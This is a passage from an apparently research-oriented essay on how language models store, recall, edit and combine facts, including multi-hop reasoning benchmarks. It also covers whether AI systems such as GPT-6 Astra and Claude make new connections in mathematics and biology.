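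How well a model generalises in this way depends on how it already represents the facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They presented these words as the places' emblems in an invented novel. The fine-tuning data gave the emblems of many places, such as the crab for Paris, but never mentioned continents or the rule. They then asked for the emblem of Munich. A model can answer correctly only by using what it already knows about Paris and Munich.

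They repeated this for 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they also trained a linear probe for each relation to test how easily the answer, such as "Europe", could be read from the model's vector for the subject. The probe's accuracy predicted how well the new relation would generalise, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

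So a model can recall two relations equally well but be able to build on one much more than the other. Mehri and Schütze call facts active if they support this kind of generalisation and inert if the model can only recall them. The errors also fit this pattern. When a fine-tuned model wrongly matched Munich with the zebra, the corresponding answer, Asia, was more often among the probe's top choices for Munich than among the original model's answers.

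The arithmetic of a single gradient step suggests why. Training on Paris changes the scores for Munich in proportion to the overlap between their vectors. Each European example therefore raises the score of "crab" for all European places if they share a strong common direction, but the examples don't help one another if the model stores the continent in a less accessible form. The study is correlational, because nobody made an inert relation easier to read and checked whether it then generalised.

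### Why a common cause may be easier than a chain

A model can identify a city from scattered distances but can't work out where Russ's spouse was born, which most people would find much easier. One difference is in what training rewards. The model can predict every distance in the fine-tuning data better by treating the code name like Paris, so hundreds of examples push the weights in the same direction and their effects add up. In the two-hop case, neither sentence rewards a link from Russ to Showing.

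Gradient descent can also take thousands of steps to find out which city fits all the distances, and it can store the result before anyone asks a question. If training has moved the vector for the code name close to the vector for Paris, the forward pass needs only a single look-up to answer a question about the unknown city's country or language, just as it would for Paris. For Russ, the model has to combine the facts after the question arrives, in one forward pass.

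A hidden cause is often familiar as well. Pretraining has given the model a representation of Paris that already connects to rivers, museums and presidents, so training on the new examples only has to link a new name to it. Hay is as new to the model as Russ, so the model has no existing representation to connect the facts about her to. The mixed case of Nadia and Scala has one new link to something familiar, and its accuracy falls between the other two. The rewritten identity statements of Ma and colleagues follow the same pattern. They turn a reversal into a guess that two descriptions that share one answer will share another.

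This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has isolated it. The tasks differ in the number of examples, the models used and the scoring of answers. If the explanation is right, models should also draw some false conclusions from closeness, as a geometric memory would. For example, Paris and Munich are on the same continent but in different countries, and a similar training set could lead a model to give them the same national emblem.

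### The same facts in the prompt

Several of these experiments also gave models the same facts in the prompt, which separates the difficulty of making the inference from the difficulty of using facts stored in the weights.

| Task | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact about an invented celebrity (GPT-3) | about 0% | 97–100% |
| Two-hop question about invented people, no written reasoning (Llama 3 8B) | chance | above chance |
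| Finding a hidden city, function or similar cause (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | succeeds on the tasks tested | fails in some cases |

Coda-Forno and colleagues trace the general claim to two 2025 papers by Lampinen and colleagues. According to one, models generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning data. The other, *Latent learning*, treats this as a general weakness of learning in the weights: a model learns what its training task requires but doesn't keep other information from the same text in a form it could use for a different task. As a remedy, the paper proposes an episodic memory, which stores past experiences and retrieves them when they are relevant.

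Attention explains much of the advantage. If the prompt contains "Ada's mother is Beth" and ends with a question about Beth, attention can match the two occurrences of her name. The vector at the first occurrence can already contain information about Ada, because her name came earlier in the sentence, so the model doesn't need a stored association from Beth to Ada. Balesni and colleagues suggest that for a two-hop question, attention can use both facts at once, and the feed-forward layers don't have to retrieve either of them.

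Prompting usually works better than fine-tuning, but on the hidden-cause tasks, Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes succeeded where the same kind of examples in the prompt did not. This fits the idea that training can spread the search for a common cause over many updates. We can also infer little from the comparison about written reasoning, which would let a model work through the distances one at a time.

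A company that wants a model to use its own documents should probably put them in the prompt if an answer may depend on reversing or combining facts. A system that searches for the documents still has to find the right ones. A search for "Ada's mother" will find the sentence about Beth, but it may not find Beth's birthplace until the model has read the first result and searched again.

### When someone changes a fact

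Editing a model raises a similar problem. Changing one fact in a model, unlike changing one entry in a database, may not update the facts that follow from it. After ROME changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, for example, the model should also place it in France and stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle.

Cohen and colleagues (2024) built the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether such related answers change. The editing methods they examined often failed to change them consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem using MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. Edited models could give the new fact when asked for it directly but mostly failed on questions that used it as one step in a chain.

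The two storage sites that Feng and colleagues found suggest one reason. ROME changes a layer in the first half of the network, at the position of the subject's name. That should help with "Which country is the Space Needle in?", where the edited fact is the first step and later layers can get from Paris to France. It should help less when the question describes the Space Needle without naming it, because the model may identify the tower only after the edited layer has run. Unlike an edit to one layer, fine-tuning can write a fact at both sites. The reverse fact also needs its own edit.

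Better chaining alone would not make the edit consistent, because the model also stores some consequences of the old fact separately, having learned them directly from the training text. Many pages say that the Space Needle is in Washington State, and the model may have learned this without deriving it from the fact about Seattle. Someone would have to find and change each of these stored consequences. Storing more conclusions during training helps the model answer questions about the world as it was, but leaves more to correct when a fact changes.

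## Finished models tested on facts from ordinary text

In experiments with invented facts, researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Testing finished models on real facts, such as those about bands, kings and chemical elements, is closer to how people use models, but it gives researchers less control. Nobody outside the company that built a model knows whether its training text stated an answer, how often, or in which order. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing and filtering their questions, but they can't remove it.

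### Most facts are stored, but many are hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, picked facts that a reader couldn't guess from the surrounding text and wrote questions about them. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions had more than one good answer.

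As before, a model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of the two tasks based on the original passage, and as knowing it only if it answers all four free-standing questions. Four multiple-choice questions test whether it can recognise the answer. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without written reasoning, and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. In a check, a marker based on GPT-5 gave the same mark 98.2 percent of the time.

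The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without written reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent with it. Most of the remaining errors were therefore on facts that the models could reproduce in the original passage.

Larger models mainly stored more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The share that it had stored but couldn't recall without written reasoning rose as high as 40 percent. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because this share can't exceed the share of facts stored, which was only 15 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model.

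Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro's results without written reasoning were:

| Source of the facts | Stored | Recalled, out of those stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least-viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

This resembles what Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies. A model that had seen only one version of each biography could recite it but not answer questions about it. Many documents probably mention a popular fact, in varied wording and contexts, while a rare fact may appear in only one or two. However, in 104 statistical comparisons, questions close to Wikipedia's wording were not detectably easier than natural rephrasings.

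### Does completing a passage prove storage?

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because the test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99 percent of the facts but all four questions for only 66 percent, even though all the tasks are equally hard. This example exaggerates the effect, because a model that answers one question about a fact is more likely to answer the others. Still, the difference between the two headline figures doesn't measure how much harder recall is.

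The passage also contains about 100 words of clues. In Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, the model produced Anya's employer from her birth date, city and university, and hardly linked it to her name. That fact would count as stored under both WikiProfile's test and the definition used here. But passing such a test doesn't show that the weights link Oasis to the Boardwalk in any way that would help the model answer a question about Oasis.

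A model might also infer the missing word from other facts. The storage test excludes written reasoning, but a model can still make inferences within a forward pass, and the newest models are fairly good at this. Such inferences would make the storage figures too high. The test could also miss stored facts that neither task brings out.

The storage test seems to pick out a real difference between facts, because it predicts which ones written reasoning will recover. In models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those that failed the storage test. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

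### Recognising an answer

GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when the question was direct and 74 percent when it was reversed. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions. The difference is much smaller than in the original reversal experiments, presumably because the training text states many facts from Wikipedia in both orders.

When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. They compare this to people who can't produce an answer but correctly predict that they would recognise it.

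Their conclusion doesn't follow from this result. Suppose a model has learned only that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and is asked which band first played there. If Oasis is one of the options, the model can recall where each band first played and choose the match, using the fact only in the direction it learned. Likewise, a model that can recall Beth from Ada but not Ada from Beth could pick Ada from a list of Beth's possible children. The result shows that models can use stored information when given the candidates, but they may still store it in only one direction.

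The same method might explain why written reasoning helps most with reverse questions. Written reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on these and by 12 points on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. A model that reasons in writing can list bands that might have played at the Boardwalk and then check each one. No one has tested whether this explains the gain, although models often list candidate answers when they reason in writing about factual questions.

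### Why written reasoning helps with a single fact

Written reasoning can help a model answer a two-hop question by naming the bridge. It is less obvious how reasoning could help with a question that needs only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this using models whose reasoning could be turned on and off, so the same weights were tested both ways. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, with up to 100 attempts per question.

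The test measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts was right, with and without reasoning. If reasoning only made the model more likely to give an answer it would have reached anyway, its advantage should shrink as $k$ grows. Instead the advantage often grew, and in some cases the success rate nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore produced right answers that the model hardly ever gave without it. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, but this comparison is imprecise because only about a tenth of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified required several steps.

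One possible explanation is that the extra text gives the model room for more computation, regardless of the text's content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then let the model answer.

| Accuracy on one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
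| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On a single attempt, meaningless filler text gave most of the benefit of real reasoning. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. On a measure that gives most weight to large numbers of attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

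Gekhman and colleagues suggest that filler helps a model get around the limited depth of a forward pass. But in an ordinary transformer, fixed filler adds positions, not layers, and the repeated words carry no intermediate results. The last position can collect information from the added positions. This might strengthen a weak association enough to produce the right answer, but it wouldn't give the model a second pass through its layers to complete the second step of a two-hop question.

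The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured over many attempts, and did much better than supplying meaningless text of similar length.

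Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but when it reasoned, it listed all ten kings. With reasoning turned off, it named the tenth king correctly when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given meaningless text instead. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in people, where thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to recall. The result also fits an associative memory, in which several related cues can retrieve an item that the question alone does not.

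This way of recalling facts is risky because the model also supplies its own cues, which can be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41 percent of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26 percent of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71 and 32 percent. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Even that doesn't prove the false facts caused the errors, because a poor start to an attempt could have led to both.

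### Ruling out shortcuts

Questions that need only one fact show how much a model fails to recall, and researchers have to set those failures aside to measure how well it combines facts. In 2023, Press and colleagues named the remaining failure the compositionality gap, where a model answers both single questions correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts later work which found that such failures varied across subjects and settings, casting doubt on whether models were really combining facts when they answered correctly.

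The gap can overstate the difficulty of combining facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer doesn't show that a model can recall a fact reliably. They therefore also required consistent answers across several wordings of each single question, which removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases that the usual check accepts.

The gap can also understate the difficulty, because a model may answer a two-hop question without using the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, but a model could answer "United States" without it, either because her name and the country occur together in many documents or because it guessed a common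 country. Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first item and answer might have occurred together in the training text.

This check is stricter than the one Biran and colleagues used, which removed a question if the model could answer it from a fragment. The stricter check still depends on estimating what is in a corpus that outsiders can't search. Yu and colleagues report that success on these filtered questions varied greatly with the type of entity, even when the models had the single facts. A good score on one kind of two-hop question may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another.

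### How many facts can current models combine in one pass?

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning turned off. Their questions come from Wikidata and chain together up to six facts about popular entities. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" chains two facts. They tested each model only on chains for which it could answer a separate question about each fact. They also removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent items.

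The three models with detailed results, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12 percent of the questions that needed four or more facts. Some of these answers may still come from shortcuts, because a web page about *Jaws* can mention Steven Spielberg's birth year even if Wikidata doesn't link the two directly. Even so, the two-fact scores are far better than those of Balesni and colleagues' models, which did no better than chance at combining two newly learned facts about invented people. Ordinary text has many sentences that connect facts through Spielberg, but no sentence did this for Hay, one of the invented people.

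When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, the same models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94 percent of the three-fact questions. This advantage also shrank as the chains grew longer. At six facts, Kimi answered 29 percent of the questions correctly and the other two models did no better than chance. The models did best on six-fact chains, at 36 to 71 percent, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names. They could then use both the prompt and their memory, although real names also make it easier to guess which answers are plausible.

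Even with the facts in the prompt, models don't seem to acquire this ability early in training. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models of up to 8 billion parameters that had been pretrained on a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt listed three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The models then had to give the birth year of someone whose year was stated only indirectly. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50 percent of the time, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The other models did not reliably beat guessing. Changing the wording or the type of question didn't help.

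The newest commercial models can apparently go much further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal post from September 2026, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that demanded an immediate answer. The interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the 540 runs of each model. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after this inventor, and each version of the question identifies Belgrade less directly:

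| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Both models have surely stored the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, so the extra step probably caused the fall from 62 to 20 percent. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five facts, including some fairly rare ones, and Sol's at two or three. Its author made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have copied the answers, although it may have skipped some of the steps.

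Running one question 50 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it handles questions of that kind. The post has no error bars, and its questions also require steps such as counting letters. We can't compare the post's percentages with those for the open models because the two sets of questions are too different. Still, the post does show that Astra can do things in a single answer step that Sol almost never managed.

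The post describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that the loop may explain the improvement. A looped model sends its results back through the same layers, so it can look up stored facts again, and it can pass back more information than a single written word would carry. This would fit the small-model experiments, where looping let a model use one copy of a fact for both look-ups but was not enough on its own. However, according to the post, OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to the loop. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether the loop caused the improvement.

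*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports similar results from a broader test, which used 37 benchmarks without written reasoning ("no-CoT" is short for "no chain of thought"). On a task that requires a series of look-ups, the older GPT-5.5 was right 63 percent of the time, while Astra made no errors even on chains of ten. This is weak evidence about stored facts, because a look-up task can put its facts in the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, so the effect that Gekhman and colleagues found is not limited to recalling facts.

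Astra may break from the earlier trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning and finds that what a model can do in a single forward pass has improved more slowly. The study measures a model's ability by how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's figure is about 3 minutes, and Astra's is estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour. The estimate for Astra is very uncertain because its scores were nearly perfect on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary, harder ones and assumed that it would fail them all.

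### The same facts, combined better or worse

Differences in architecture and size are not the only reasons why one model combines facts better than another. Yu and colleagues compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had gone through different kinds of training after pretraining. All three reliably recalled nearly the same share of single facts. The test then asked them about two dates together, as in "which came first, the telephone or flight?", using only cases where the model could answer about each fact separately:

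| Model | Later training | Reliable single facts | Failed to combine two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Rewards for correct final answers | 87.7% | 0% of 17 questions |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Human preferences | 89.9% | 12% of 25 questions |
| DeepHermes 3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% of 19 questions |

DeepHermes gave nine wrong answers out of 19 and Qwen3 gave none out of 17, a difference of 47 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its true size is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the failure rates run from about 24 to 71 percent for DeepHermes and from 0 to 20 percent for Qwen3. The two models also started from different pretrained models, so their later training may not be the whole cause.

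To isolate the effect of later training, Yu and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, in different ways. Rewarding correct final answers worked much better than imitating reasoning with the same data and computation. On questions that combined four facts, the reward training reduced failures by 45 to 62 percentage points, while reliable recall of the single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. So later training can improve a model's ability to combine facts without teaching it many new ones. The improvement carried over only weakly to questions with more facts than the model had practised on, which suggests the model had not learned a general method.

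These results can't be compared directly with scores on two-hop questions, because a model comparing two dates can look up both at the same time. The form of the task mattered at least as much as the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3 failed on 38 percent of questions about which event came next but on 93 percent of those that required putting events in order. Written reasoning reduced failures to between a fifth and a third of their previous level, so most of the failures came from having to answer without it.

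Yu and colleagues also put invented facts in the prompt and found that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct still failed on 89 percent of the 36 questions whose parts it could answer. They conclude that the difficulty is in combining facts, not looking them up. This holds for that model and those tasks, but the sample is small. The much larger models in ImplicitHop had no trouble combining two facts given in the prompt, so having to retrieve the facts from memory does seem to make a big difference for them.

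### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

In all these tests, the question makes clear which facts the model needs. In practical work, a model often has to work out which of the facts it knows are relevant. In *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving models pairs of patents with very similar texts and asking whether they described the same invention. No pair did, because patent examiners had judged each invention to be new, but Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for about 70 percent of the pairs.

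The model may have lacked the technical knowledge to tell the inventions apart, or it may have had the knowledge without using it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers asked the model what background knowledge would help, and had it write six questions about each patent. They then tested it again on 5,000 pairs under three conditions:

1. The model saw only its own questions.
2. It also saw its own answers to them.
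3. It saw answers that it had written with the help of passages from scientific papers.

The questions alone helped a little, and the model's own answers helped much more. Answers based on scientific papers gave a further, smaller improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the errors occurred because the model didn't use knowledge it had, since it could supply most of the useful information itself when given the questions. The procedure resembles the experiment with the kings of Nepal, where facts the model had produced helped it reach an answer it couldn't give directly.

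This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the right answer was always that the patents were different. Anything that made the model say "yes" less often would have raised its score, even without a better understanding of the patents. Some of the models did have a strong bias toward one answer. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer "yes" both when asked whether two patents were the same and when asked whether they were different. The extra text could also have helped by giving the model more positions to compute with, as the repeated "Let me think." did for Gemini. Tests with filler of equal length, and with pairs of texts that describe the same invention, would show how much of the improvement came from the knowledge in the answers.

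## Whether models connect scattered knowledge in scientific work

Wu and colleagues gave their models two patents to compare. Scientists are often not told what to compare, and must notice for themselves that a result from one field bears on a problem in another. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had never done this, in a question that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Dwarkesh's Question*. He said that the models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge but had failed to "make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure.

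### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The information scientist Don Swanson had described this kind of discovery in 1986, calling it "undiscovered public knowledge". People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the small blood vessels of their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Medical papers reported that these patients often had unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson connected them and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small trial in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that it delayed attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose attacks came from another disease.

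This has the form of a two-hop question, with the state of the blood as the bridge. Unlike the birthplace of Ada's mother, though, the conclusion was only a reasonable guess, which someone had to test. Swanson also had no question to start from that named both halves. A prompt can give away more or less of such a connection:

| Prompt | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|
| Might fish oil help people with Raynaud's syndrome? | The link through the blood |
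| What might help people with Raynaud's syndrome? | The link and the fish oil |
| Please summarise this paper on fish oil. | The link, Raynaud's syndrome and a reason to bring it up |

Patel's question is mainly about the last row. Nearly all experiments on two-hop questions resemble the middle row, because the questions name the starting point and the relations to follow.

### People miss connections too

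One reply to Patel is that people also overlook what their knowledge implies. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection. Millions of people looked at good maps of the Atlantic without suggesting that the continents had moved. A lack of discoveries therefore doesn't prove that a system fails to understand what it has learned.

But this reply doesn't fully answer Patel. Most doctors who treated Raynaud's had presumably never read the papers on fish oil, which would explain why they missed the connection. A language model, however, may have trained on the papers about both subjects. Nobody has ever memorised an entire medical literature, so we can't check Patel's claim about what such a person would notice.

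The economist Tyler Cowen gave another reply in 2023, saying he thought the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He later wrote on Marginal Revolution that this was less clear, and that Patel had received no good answers. Cowen's first reply is plausible for connections that a good question would bring out, as when Wu and colleagues' models did better after answering their own questions. It doesn't help when the right question is hard to find.

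### Searching when nobody has asked

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points to two differences between models and human researchers. A finished model's weights don't change as people use it, so it can't build on what it worked out yesterday. It also does nothing between prompts. People keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes have an idea about something they haven't considered for years. Gwern suggests the brain may be testing combinations of memories in the background, but admits not knowing how.

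The essay proposes a similar procedure for language models:

1. A program picks two passages at random from a large store of text.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as a hypothesis or an analogy.
3. A second prompt asks a model to act as critic and score the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other passages. Developers could also train a model on them.

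The loop would avoid some of the difficulties seen in the earlier experiments, because the model would have both passages in its prompt and room to reason in writing. If developers trained a model on the results, it could store the derived consequences as facts. The loop also doesn't need to sample three passages at a time, because it can store a useful pair and combine it with a third passage later. It would miss ideas that need three passages when no pair of them yields anything interesting, though Gwern thinks these may be too rare to matter.

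The loop would be expensive because a million facts form about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guesses from the human case that background search might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and also suggests a good system might cost about 100 times as much per task. Neither figure was measured. Restricting the search to a user's own subject would save money, but the most valuable connections may be between distant subjects.

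The critic could be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose that one pair in a million yields a valuable idea, and that the critic wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. Even if it never rejects a good idea, it will approve about a thousand bad ones for each good one. Gwern assumes that judging an idea is often easier than having it, but also warns that the search may favour bad ideas that the critic mistakenly approves. This is much less of a difficulty in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in medicine, where testing a hypothesis requires a trial.

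### New theorems from published ideas

Patel asked this question well before early August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Mathematicians then compared the proofs with earlier papers, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes what they found in two cases.

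One result concerned groups, which are algebraic structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups are sofic, and Astra proved that at least one is not. The proof's main step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first but later thought it was less novel than it had seemed.

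A proof that joins published ideas is, however, better evidence on Patel's question than one that doesn't visibly draw on earlier work. He asked for new connections between things that people already knew, and this appears to be one. But the two ideas were much closer to each other than fish oil and Raynaud's were. Fournier-Facio cites both papers as evidence that people were already making progress on this problem. OpenAI had also chosen the problem, so the model was given a specific question to settle.

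The other result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. The proof's central idea is an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper didn't credit them. Miller considers the omission research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates. Nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the model recalled the 2016 argument or worked it out independently.

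The computation was cheap by research standards. Scientific American gives the total cost as $2,000, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, understood OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In the same post, he describes Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography, which used $100,000 of tokens. People can give a model a good deal of direction without supplying any of the ideas, as in that search, where the prompts included the reminder "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

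### How often the search succeeds

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports the failures as well. Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 important and difficult problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left unsolved. All were still open in August 2026, so no model could have learned a published solution. A model had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each problem, with no human help and a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours.

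Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more. It succeeded on all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, so those two solutions probably weren't luck. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

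The Lean requirement probably lowered the score. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős in an 18-page proof that needed 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model can therefore find the right connection but reach its spending limit before it completes the formal proof.

These results give less evidence about knowledge stored in the weights. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so an idea in a proof may have come from a paper the model opened during the attempt. The checking software can confirm that a proof is valid, but not where its ideas came from or whether combining them was new. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it was still waiting for mathematicians to examine the five solutions.

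By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for roughly 9 percent of the problems. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to include.

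The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but some of the most prominent did not, including one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but not the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether a prompt suggested a useful method or field.

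Checking had only begun, and the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, which is good evidence that those proofs are valid if the Lean statements express the intended theorems. Mathematicians will have to compare each proof with the literature, as they did for sofic groups, to find out how many make a new connection.

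### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026) credits Claude with a discovery in biology made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that nobody had characterised.

About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They used about 210 million tokens in total (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*), or roughly a thousand per enzyme. The agents narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. In one of them, found in viruses that infect bacteria, the enzyme's gene sat beside a second gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Biologists already knew of the enzyme but apparently had not recognised the significance of the DNA around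 it. An agent noticed a resemblance to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

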